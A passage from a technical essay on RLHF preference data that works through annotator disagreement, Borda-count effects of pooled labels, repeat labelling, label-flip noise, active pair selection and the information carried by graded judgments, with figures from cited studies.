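Anonymous labels also don't show how strongly people prefer one poem to the other. The average reward difference is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 in favour of the looser poem, although the couplets win more votes. A different pool, in which everyone prefers the couplets by only 0.07, would give the looser poem the same 48 percent of votes, so no number of anonymous labels on this pair can distinguish the two pools.

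### What training on pooled labels maximises

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that if annotators belong to two or more types with different rewards, a developer can't learn from anonymous labels which output has the highest average reward. Standard training instead ranks outputs by Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers an output to a randomly chosen alternative. Shirali and colleagues adapt this result from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. The proof is for DPO with a very large number of labels, but similar reasoning applies to reward models.

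Their example has three equally common types of reader and three summaries. The last row, which we calculated from their rewards, gives each summary's Borda count against the other two.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

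The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Type A readers much prefer the long summary to the medium one, but they vote for the long one only 95 percent of the time. Types B and C mildly prefer the medium one and vote for it 73 percent of the time, so together they narrowly outvote type A. A single set of scores reproduces all these vote shares exactly, so Bradley's test of fit would not detect a problem.

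The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer samples. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, type A annotators assign rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and type B annotators assign 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. Pooled training ranks the second response first if the third makes up 2 percent of the sampled alternatives, but ranks the first response first if the third makes up 4 percent. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this effect. The researchers also estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, and found that changing the sampling mix could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136.

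A developer that knows only which labels came from the same person can still estimate how much the reward difference between two responses varies from person to person, and use that estimate to partly correct the training penalty.

A full correction takes more information, such as a label from every type on every pair. The odds that all types pick the first output rather than the second are the product of their separate odds. The logarithm of those odds is therefore the sum of the types' reward differences, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. But this method uses only the sets of labels in which all types agree. For the long and medium summaries, all three types would pick the long one 6.9 percent of the time and the medium one 2.5 percent of the time, so the developer would discard about nine sets in ten. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any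 direct method of this kind that finds the best policy must discard disagreements. If the developer can identify the types, they can avoid discarding labels by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the models' scores.

A simulation tested the unanimity method with annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Reward models trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6 percent of test pairs, while those trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9 percent. The simulation redrew the labels on each pair until all annotator types agreed, so the comparison does not account for the discarded labels.

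Average reward isn't obviously the correct target either. Each annotator's rewards are measured relative to their own noise, so someone who chooses very consistently is treated as having strong preferences. The humour group's reward difference of 4 could mean that they like the funnier poem much more, or only that they choose it very consistently. Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine people's rewards is partly a social and policy question.

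### Answers made up on the spot

People also answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some feedback used to train language models has the same problem. They studied two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales: PRISM, which has scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One PRISM annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

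The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone scored identical replies differently. They judged that 25 gave no plausible basis for any preference, and that 14 involved considerations that could count for or against a reply, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. They selected cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so these counts don't show how often there is no plausible basis for a preference.

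According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority's harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The paper's details support smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the PluriHarms annotators. If both halves gave equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

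The 18.6 percent is harder to trace. An appendix describes repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking the majority. Compared with draws from everyone, the majority changed for 17 prompts when the draws came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6 percent could be the 17 prompts out of about 91, or both counts combined out of about 150. In the second case, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11 percent of classifications. The appendix also doesn't compare this with removing half of the annotators at random, which would probably change some close majorities too.

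Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general, not by whether people changed their answers. Someone who correctly sees that some prompts about self-harm are much worse than others would also score as less consistent. People with high inconsistency scores gave lower harm ratings, so they weren't simply adding random noise around the same average. This doesn't show that their ratings were less genuine, and the researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

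In Wu's experiment on people, fifty participants picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice, but on 200 occasions the explanation page showed the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. This is good evidence that people don't reliably remember what they chose or why, but it doesn't show that they would choose differently if asked again.

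Unstable choices can still be informative. Thurstone's model assumes that impressions fluctuate, and someone who picks one output three times out of four has a weak but measurable preference for it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the fluctuation comes from legitimate considerations, but they object to treating answers the same way when they have no preference behind them or shift with wording or the order of the outputs.

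### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a pair shows how much disagreement comes from individuals changing their answers. Write pᵢ for one annotator's own probability of picking the first output. That annotator gives the same label twice with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². If repeat answers are independent, averaging over the pool gives

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × the variance of pᵢ.

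In the pool with the humour group, two different people agree on the poems 50 percent of the time, but the same person asked twice gives the same answer 71 percent of the time. In the pool where everyone barely prefers the couplets, both rates are 50 percent. Repeat labels from the same person therefore distinguish the two pools, which anonymous single labels could not do.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68.0 percent. The rate was 73.9 percent where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 percent where they had called it "slightly better", although with so few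 pairs that difference could be chance.

If the repeats contained no ties, 68 percent self-agreement means, by the earlier bounds, that a label carries 0.28 to 0.36 bits about the annotator's own choice probability. The scale allowed ties, though, so some of the 24 changed answers may have been ties. The self-agreement rate is similar to many published rates of agreement between different people. This doesn't establish that most disagreement is people disagreeing with themselves, because these participants judged answers written for them personally, and no one else's labels on the same pairs are available for comparison.

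Other evidence points to lasting differences between people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings stayed stable when they saw the same pair again later in reverse order. But the correlation between different annotators' ratings was 0.45 for similarity of meaning and 0.69 for similarity of form. The study measured similarity rather than preference, but evidently annotators can be consistent in their own judgments and still disagree with each other.

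Repeats can also help a developer to tell carelessness from an unusual opinion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If an expert checks the labels, a careful annotator with different tastes can look careless, and on close pairs even careful people with the same tastes often disagree. In three of the four preference datasets they examined, a reliable expert check would take roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator. When annotators check themselves, the agreement rate is

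1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ is the chance that a careful annotator effectively guesses the second time. The formula doesn't depend on how the rest of the pool would vote. It works best if δ is small, which the 68 percent result makes doubtful. At that rate η(1 − δ) is only 0.36, so either people guessed on most pairs or careful people often changed their minds.

Repeating items adds little work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of them, with at least 20 other items in between so that annotators don't answer from memory. They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Twenty repeats give a standard error of about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to raise suspicion about someone who always guesses but not to rank careful annotators.

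Self-agreement can't reveal a stable bias. The length-driven annotators in the first example would repeat 82 percent of their labels. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an extreme case among AI judges, in which one model scored 0.979 out of 1 for repeatability on a benchmark but changed 36.7 percent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Reversing the order on the repeat would expose that bias, but not a preference for length. It also wouldn't help if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive, and both apply their reading consistently.

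### When pooled labels are enough

Pooled labels still predict what most people choose on pairs like the ones annotators judged, whatever the reasons behind the votes, as long as future users resemble the annotators. They can also rank systems by popularity. In Ideation Arena, where experts agreed on only 56.8 percent of pairs, Chen and colleagues recalculated the ranking 200 times using half of the annotators, and the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.980. The ranking would be just as stable if all the annotators shared a bias.

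The reply is weaker once training turns votes into scores. In the three-response example, the second response narrowly wins a majority against each of the others, yet training ranks the first response highest when the third makes up 4 percent of the alternatives. The Borda count gives more weight to large wins over common alternatives, so the response it ranks highest isn't always the one most people would choose in each comparison.

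Pooled labels are therefore enough to forecast votes between two systems, or to choose a default style when majority rule is acceptable. They aren't enough to check proofs or medical advice, where a popular answer can be wrong, or to make decisions in which a minority has much more at stake. An assistant that adapts to each user also needs labels linked to individual annotators, which a developer can collect by storing an annotator ID with each label.

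## How many noisy labels a reward model needs

A developer who can afford three labels can ask three annotators about one pair of outputs, or ask one annotator about each of three pairs. Suppose two annotators agree with each other 70 percent of the time, make errors independently and are equally accurate. Each label carries 0.31 bits about the correct answer, so labels on three separate pairs carry 0.94 bits in total. Three labels on the same pair carry only 0.64 bits.

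Votes on the same pair give partly redundant information. The first carries 0.31 bits, the second adds 0.19 and the third adds 0.14. All three annotators agree 55 percent of the time, in which case their choice is right with probability 0.99. Otherwise the vote splits two to one, and the developer knows no more than after a single vote because two opposing votes cancel out.

If the developer stores only the majority's choice, the three votes carry less information, 0.57 bits, because unanimous and split votes are recorded the same way. The majority is right 91 percent of the time. By the 1/(2q − 1)² rule, its choice is worth about 1.7 single labels for training, though it takes three labels to produce. Under this rule, a majority of three is never worth more than 2.25 single labels, however noisy the annotators are.

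At 70 percent agreement, three votes per pair are cheaper than one if preparing a pair costs more than about 1.9 times as much as a vote. Two chatbot answers usually cost far less to generate than to read. GDPval is an exception because its work products took far longer to make than to compare.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, note that developers usually collect at most one label per comparison. For comparisons with several labels, Xiao, Shi and colleagues propose training on the majority's choice. They prove that the reward model then gives the top score to any response that beats every other one by majority vote, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. However, a 51 percent majority and a 99 percent majority produce the same label, so training on it discards the size of the difference.

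### Experiments on repeated labelling

*Get Another Label?* by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) is the classic study of whether to collect more votes on the same examples or label new ones. They trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on 12 datasets with known answers, and simulated annotators who gave the wrong answer at a fixed rate. On a mushroom dataset, with a label accuracy of 0.6 and 100 starting examples, extra votes on the same examples improved the classifier more than new examples did. With a label accuracy of 0.8 and 50 starting examples, new examples improved it more.

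Two annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 would agree on only 52 percent of pairs, while two with an accuracy of 0.8 would agree on 68 percent. Most published agreement rates for preference labels are closer to 68 percent, the case in which new examples worked better. However, the two experiments are hard to compare because they also started from different numbers of examples, and 50 examples may be too few to learn from even with perfect labels.

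The result at 0.6 seems to contradict the calculation above, in which new pairs are always better if they are free. That calculation assumes a learner that picks the best rule from a fixed list. A decision tree can also grow extra branches to fit individual wrong labels, so cleaner labels may help it more than the calculation predicts. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, cite later work which found that the choice between new examples and repeated labels depends on how flexible the classifier is. Their method gives less weight to workers who seem unreliable. They prove that with this method, labeling many examples once each is better once workers are accurate enough, and their experiments on image collections support this.

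Sheng and colleagues also tested what happens when a new example costs three times as much as a label. At a label accuracy of 0.6, buying five votes for every example beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

Accuracy improved further when the extra votes went to examples where both the existing votes and the classifier were uncertain. This gave an average accuracy of 79.5 percent, compared with 73.7 percent when the extra votes were spread evenly. Picking the examples with the most evenly split votes worked badly, because it put most of the extra votes on a few examples and never added votes to those where the first few annotators had all been wrong.

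### When repeat votes are worth buying

Repeat votes are more useful in a test set, which a developer may use for years to judge many models. If annotators agree 70 percent of the time and are all equally accurate, a perfect reward model would match 82 percent of single labels but 91 percent of three-vote majorities. A real 5-point gap in accuracy between two models would shrink to 3.2 points when measured against single labels, but only to 4.1 points against majorities.

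Whether to collect more items or more ratings per item depends on the measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated ratings to study when a test can reliably tell two models apart. When the measure was the average distance between a model's scores and people's scores, more ratings per item helped most, and a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters. When the measure counted wins, more items with fewer ratings each worked better. Preference accuracy is closer to counting wins, so a developer who only wants to know which of two reward models is better should probably label more pairs rather than collect more labels per pair.

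These figures may be too low if the same raters judge many items, since a harsh rater judges all of them harshly. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number of raters for one dataset of toxic comments rose from 9 to 20 when distinct groups of raters each judged a batch of items.

A developer also needs some repeated pairs to measure the agreement rate. Checking individual annotators may take fewer repeated pairs. Khetan and colleagues estimate each worker's accuracy from one label per example by comparing the worker's labels with the trained model's predictions, which works if each worker labels enough examples. With preference labels, this method, like expert checks, can make careful annotators with unusual tastes look careless.

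Finally, a developer may run out of pairs. Once someone has labeled each of the only 200 pairs of specialist reports available, any further labels must be second votes. Even then, the value of a second vote depends on what else the developer knows. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers checked whether images matched descriptions of what parts of a neural network respond to. For most budgets, two raters per image gave the lowest error when the researchers started with no estimate of the answer, and one rater was enough when another model supplied a good estimate.

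### The accuracy ceiling

Noisy labels also limit how well a reward model can score on a test made of similar labels. If the model knows nothing about the annotator, its best prediction for a new label is the response the pool chooses more often. This prediction matches the label with probability max(p, 1 − p), which equals (1 + √x)/2, where x = (2p − 1)².

The average of x is 2a − 1, as before. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than the number itself, so the average of √x is at least 2a − 1. The square root curve also bends downwards, so the average can't exceed √(2a − 1). The highest possible accuracy therefore lies between

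a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

This gives a ceiling of 60 to 72 percent at 60 percent agreement, 70 to 82 percent at 70 percent, and 80 to 89 percent at 80 percent. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is lowest if annotators are evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest, and highest if all pairs are equally hard. With normally distributed reward differences and 70 percent agreement, it is 78 percent, as calculated earlier.

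A reward model that scores 76 percent on labels like these may therefore have reached its limit, or may have up to 6 points left to gain. A third vote on each pair gives no new information about the limit, because the share of unanimous triples depends only on the agreement rate, but a fourth vote does. At 70 percent agreement, four annotators would be unanimous on 44.5 percent of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on 47.5 percent if every pair were either a coin flip or obvious. Telling even these two extremes apart takes about 1,100 pairs, or 4,400 votes.

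A reward model near the ceiling has little left to learn about which output annotators prefer on such pairs. It can still learn about the size of the differences and about kinds of output the test doesn't include.

No single number of labels is enough for every reward model, and the gains from more data are often small well before it is clear that accuracy has stopped improving. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an estimate from OpenAI's work on summaries that doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percent, up to 65,000 labels. In the paper's own experiments, doubling the data helped most on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, where average gains were 2.4 to 4.7 percent depending on the model. The paper also cites Meta's finding that a reward model was still improving at 2.9 million labels.

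### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin tested the effect of noise by swapping the preferred and rejected outputs in a random share of training pairs. They trained reward models on four public datasets, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the reward models kept 79 to 95 percent of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. The researchers conclude that flipped labels have little effect until they make up 30 to 40 percent of the total.

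That conclusion is too generous for some of the models, because random guessing already scores 50 percent. The worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data, kept 79 percent of its best accuracy. If that best accuracy was 70 percent, the model would score only 55 percent, and random guessing would equal 71 percent of it. The other 15 combinations of model and dataset kept about 85 percent or more.

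Even where reward model accuracy held up, the labels had lost most of their information. If the original annotators agreed with each other 70 percent of the time, flipping 30 percent of their labels lowers label accuracy from 0.82 to 0.63 and the information per label from 0.31 to 0.05 bits. By the 1/(2q − 1)² rule, the flips multiply the number of labels needed by 1/0.4², or 6.25, so they should do about as much harm as discarding five sixths of the data.

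That is equivalent to halving the dataset 2.6 times. At 2.4 to 4.7 percent per halving, accuracy on SafeRLHF should fall by roughly 6 to 12 percent. The measured losses were 6 to 15 percent, close for such a rough calculation. The reward models tolerated the flips largely because they had more labels than they needed for that level of accuracy. A developer with only a few thousand labels shouldn't expect the same tolerance.

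*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly small drop in accuracy for a model trained on graded preferences. Random noise in a quarter of the labels lowered its score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 84.3 to 80.4 percent.

The reward models' confidence fell more visibly, with predicted probabilities moving towards 0.5 as Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped more labels. On one dataset, where the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, flipping 30 percent of the labels reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.18 to 0.09.

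### Why the ranking survives and the scale doesn't

If a share η of labels is flipped at random, an output that would have won with probability p now wins with probability (1 − η)p + η(1 − p). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, work out what this does to the reward difference. Rearranging their formula, a reward model with unlimited labels learns

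ln((e^d + r)/(1 + re^d)), where r = η/(1 − η),

instead of d. For example:

| True reward difference | Learned with 10 percent flips | Learned with 30 percent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 0.85 |

As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the learned difference in score between two outputs has the same sign as the true difference and grows with it, so the better output still scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, so with enough labels, the flipped ones don't change it.

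Flipped labels shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones. With 30 percent flips, a difference of 1 shrinks to 37 percent of its true size and a difference of 4 shrinks to 20 percent. As a result, the differences no longer add up. If one poem is better than a second by 1, and the second is better than a third by 1, the labels imply a gap of 0.37 for each of those pairs but 0.63 between the first and third. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so the reward model can only approximate them.

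Noise can also harm the ranking when labels are limited. Flipping 30 percent of labels shrinks small differences by a factor of 2.5 while the sampling error stays about the same, so close pairs more often end up in the wrong order. If flips are concentrated on one kind of pair, those pairs can be ranked wrongly even with unlimited labels, as in Angluin and Laird's example.

Wang and colleagues also propose a training penalty that reverses the shrinkage. The developer has to guess the flip rate, and they prove that guessing too high does no harm. But they assume that without flips every annotator would pick the same output. The penalty corrects for mistakes, but when annotators differ in taste, it exaggerates the majority's lead. For example, if nobody makes careless errors and the pool splits 60 to 40, a developer who assumes 30 percent of labels are flipped would recover a split of 75 to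 25.

### What flips do to the trained language model

The scale of the scores matters once the developer uses them to train a language model. Training usually weighs the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If all rewards shrink, the penalty counts for more and the model changes less. The developer can offset a uniform shrinkage by lowering the penalty, but no single adjustment restores the difference between a slight flaw and a serious one. A reward model may also memorise particular errors in its labels, which the language model then learns to exploit (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026).

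*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how label noise affects the finished model. The researchers used DPO to train a small language model to write summaries and hold helpful conversations. A larger reward model served as the perfect annotator, and the researchers added errors to its choices. They counted how often the reward model scored the trained model's output above the untrained model's.

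Below 30 percent noise, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent noise, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent noise but did harm at 50 percent, where the labels were random. Whether the errors were spread evenly or concentrated on close pairs made no significant difference.

The acceleration roughly matches the label-count rule. Under that rule, going from 20 to 30 percent noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 2.25, while going from 35 to 45 percent multiplies it by 9.

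Under the assumptions used earlier, agreement rates of 60 to 80 percent correspond to error rates of 28 to 11 percent. Ordinary preference labels would then fall in the range where extra noise does limited damage. Gao and colleagues put the usual noise rate higher, at 20 to 40 percent, and Wang and colleagues repeat that range. The higher figures seem to come partly from treating disagreement as error. For human votes on MT-Bench, Gao and colleagues list 19 to 37 percent noise, which matches the disagreement rates implied by 81 and 63 percent agreement. But two annotators who disagree on 19 percent of pairs would each be wrong on only about 11 percent, and the 37 percent also includes cases where only one judge called a tie.

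Other experiments add flips to human labels, which already contain annotators' errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) and *CompassDPO* (2026) both report that ordinary DPO gets worse quickly as flips increase, and that versions designed for noisy labels hold up better. Even the most resistant method in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, predicting 66.2 percent of held-out preferences without added flips and 58.8 percent with 40 percent of labels flipped.

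### Choosing better pairs

A developer can also get more from the same number of labels by choosing which pairs to have annotated. The largest reported gain is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), where a method using fewer than 20,000 labels matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000.

For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses. The reward model has 100 small add-on networks that each predict the choice probability for every pair of responses, and the method selects the pair on which their predictions vary most for labeling. This avoids selecting pairs known to be evenly split, because the networks would all predict 0.5 for them. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the method ranked "positive" against "Neutral" as the most useful comparison. The least useful was between two responses that both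 said the comment was positive.

Choosing which pairs to label accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. The method also updates the language model after every 64 labels, so later comparisons use responses from the improved model, whereas the standard method takes all its pairs from the original model. Updating this way beat the standard method even when the pairs were chosen at random.

The tenfold gain was measured with simulated annotators. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, gave a choice probability for each pair, and the program drew the label at random from it. The same reward model judged the final results. The label noise followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with none of the shared biases or lasting differences in taste found among people.

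Asghari and colleagues also project that one million chosen labels would match a billion under the standard method, a 1,000-fold gain. They extrapolated this from fitted curves, and a billion labels is about 5,000 times the 200,000 in the headline comparison. Since a million labels carry at most a million bits, the projection implies that the standard method's labels would each supply, on average, at most 0.001 bits of the information the chosen labels provide. That is conceivable if nearly all the later labels are redundant, but nobody has tested it.

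Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, report that a method called Swiss InfoGain needed about 86 percent fewer comparisons. The method is based on the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, which pairs players with similar scores. Their test was also a simulation, in which 100 items had randomly assigned values and a formula decided each comparison. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons to estimate the values as well as a Bradley–Terry fit did with more than 17,500 random ones.

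The method favours pairs with the largest p(1 − p), whose outcomes are hardest to predict, and doesn't calculate information gain as its name suggests. Houlsby and colleagues warned against essentially this rule. It may work here because the items start out unknown, so a prediction near 50% often reflects ignorance about them. The setting is also far from training a reward model. One hundred items make only 4,950 pairs, so the random method compared each pair more than three times on average, while a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared.

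Smaller experiments with language models show more modest gains. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used another reward model as the annotator. With 1,400 labels, choosing pairs instead of sampling them at random raised accuracy from 56.1 to 59.7 percent, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 labels, it raised accuracy from 54.9 to 63.5 percent, but in a single run and with the best of five settings. The random-pair baseline did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests chance had a large effect on these figures.

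*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a nine-month effort by fewer than 20 trained human annotators working alongside AI systems. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model. Training on 290,000 checked pairs produced an 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The gain came from both checking labels and selecting pairs, and the two effects can't be separated. Each human annotation cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, 200,000 labels would cost $20,000 to $140,000, and a tenfold saving would be worth $18,000 to $126,000 if it held for human annotators.

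## What a graded judgment adds

An annotator who prefers one of two outputs usually has some idea of how much better it is. A graded judgment records this information, which a preference label leaves out. The simplest graded scale adds only a tie option to the two existing choices.

A scale with k levels can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is 2.3 bits for five levels, 2.8 for seven, and 3 for an eight-point scale like Anthropic's early one. The maximum for seven levels is nearly three times the one bit a binary preference label can carry, but, as with ties, much of the extra entropy can be noise.

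### The full reading and its sign

For a better estimate, suppose that an annotator comparing two poems forms an impression of the reward difference, equal to d plus normally distributed noise. Call this impression the reading. An ideal graded judgment reports the whole reading, while a preference label reports only its sign. Suppose also that d is normally distributed with mean 0 across pairs, and that putting the reading on a scale adds no further noise.

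Let ρ be the share of the readings' variance that comes from d and not from noise. It is also the correlation between two annotators' readings of the same pairs. Once d is known, only a share 1 − ρ of the variance remains. The entropy of a normal quantity changes by half the logarithm of the change in its variance, so the full reading carries

−½ log₂(1 − ρ) bits

about d. The agreement rate gives ρ, because two normal readings with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

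a = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

At 70 percent agreement, ρ = sin 36° = 0.588, so the full reading carries −½ log₂(1 − 0.588) = 0.64 bits. The sign carries 0.34 bits, which is the average of 1 − H(p) over the pairs, with p taken from Thurstone's normal curve.

| Agreement on the sign | Correlation between readings | Bits in the sign | Bits in the full reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
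| 70 percent | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 80 percent | 0.81 | 0.55 | 1.19 | 2.2 |

At ordinary agreement rates, a perfect graded judgment carries about as much information as two preference labels. The ratio rises with agreement because a label records only the sign of the difference, which carries at most one bit. As agreement falls towards 50 percent, the ratio falls towards π/2, or about 1.57.

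At 70 percent agreement, the sign carries 0.24 bits about which output is better, while the full reading carries 0.34 because a strong reading is more likely to have the right sign. The full reading also carries 0.30 bits about the size of the difference, compared with about 0.1 for the sign.

A coarse scale captures most of this. Suppose annotators can answer "much better" or "slightly better" in either direction, and about a third of their answers are "much better". At 70 percent agreement, this four-level label carries about 0.53 bits out of a nominal maximum of 2. More levels, however many, could add at most another 0.11 bits.

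People can also place things on a scale only with limited precision. George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* reviewed experiments in which people identified single stimuli, such as tones that differed only in pitch. Their answers typically carried about 2.6 bits, enough to tell six or seven levels apart without error, and adding more levels barely increased that amount. This limit hardly matters for preferences, because noise already keeps the information in a graded judgment well below 2.6 bits.

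The assumption that grading adds no noise matters much more. At 70 percent agreement, if grading raised the standard deviation of the noise by 53 percent, the graded judgment would carry only 0.34 bits, the same as the sign, and the correlation between two annotators' grades would be 0.38 instead of 0.59. At 60 percent agreement, a 35 percent increase would be enough to cancel the gain.

### When numbers are noisier than comparisons

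In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the difference in noise between numerical ratings and direct comparisons varied widely by task. The table below covers the five tasks with known answers. The first two columns give the share of pairs that workers put in the wrong order when they compared the items directly and when they gave each item a number. The last two columns convert those error rates to bits of information about the true difference, using the same normal model.

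| Task | Errors, direct comparison | Errors, from numbers | Bits, direct comparison | Bits, from numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

By this calculation, the numbers carried more information about circles and ages than comparisons did, despite the extra errors. A worker who guesses that two people are 30 and 60 has reported a large difference, which a comparison can't record. For distances and spelling mistakes, the numbers were so noisy that they carried almost no information.

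However, workers took about twice as long to give numbers for circles and ages, and the extra information doesn't make up for the extra time. One advantage of numbers is that a developer can use them to compare any two items, even if nobody judged those items side by side.

Shah and colleagues also prove limits on how accurately each method can estimate the quality of a set of items. With either method, the average squared error falls in proportion to the number of judgments, so the better choice depends on how noisy each judgment is. Their limits are too loose to settle most practical cases. Even for items of similar quality, comparisons are guaranteed to be more accurate only if the noise in a score is more than about nine times the noise in a comparison, and scores only if it is less than about a seventieth. The practical advice is to try both methods on a few items with known answers.

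*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* traces the usual argument for scores to the data processing inequality, the theorem that no calculation on data can add information to it. The theorem doesn't settle whether scores carry more information than comparisons, because people don't seem to compare by scoring each item and subtracting. It does apply when an annotator picks a winner and then says how much better it is. The developer can always delete the strength and keep the pick, so the two answers together carry at least as much information as the pick alone, unless the extra question changes how people choose. Asking for a strength of preference is therefore safer than replacing the comparison with two separate scores.

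### How reliable expert scores are

Experts may also be inconsistent when they score separately. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested language models on German university tax law exams. The reference answers consist of legal statements, each worth a set number of points, and graders can give partial credit for each one. Three evaluators with a background in tax law independently graded 20 statements, and all three gave the same score on only 3.

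The graders' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.367, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. This share corresponds to ρ in the normal model, where one such score carries 0.33 bits, slightly less than a preference label from annotators who agree 70 percent of the time. If the graders had used these scores to decide which of two answers was better, they would have agreed only about 62 percent of the time.

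These figures are rough because, with only 20 statements, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. This version of the measure also counts consistent differences in strictness between graders as disagreement, though these would cancel out if the same person scored both outputs. Wind and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to statements that an answer only partly satisfied, where the grader has discretion.

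The average of several graders' scores carries more information than a single score. If the graders' errors are independent, the average of three scores would have a reliability of 0.63 and carry 0.73 bits. On a larger set of 59 statements, Wind and colleagues found that average human scores and an automated grader ranked the answers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

Business-school graders also often gave the same answer different partial credit. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with grading experience each wrote their own criteria for a case question and then graded an AI model's answer. The automated grader's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with theirs, yet the annotators rated 96 percent of those scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. Apparently they saw a range of scores as defensible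 for the same answer, so a developer who stores a single number from that range records more precision than the grader intended. Only ten answers had scores from all three annotators, so this evidence too is limited.

### Grading in money

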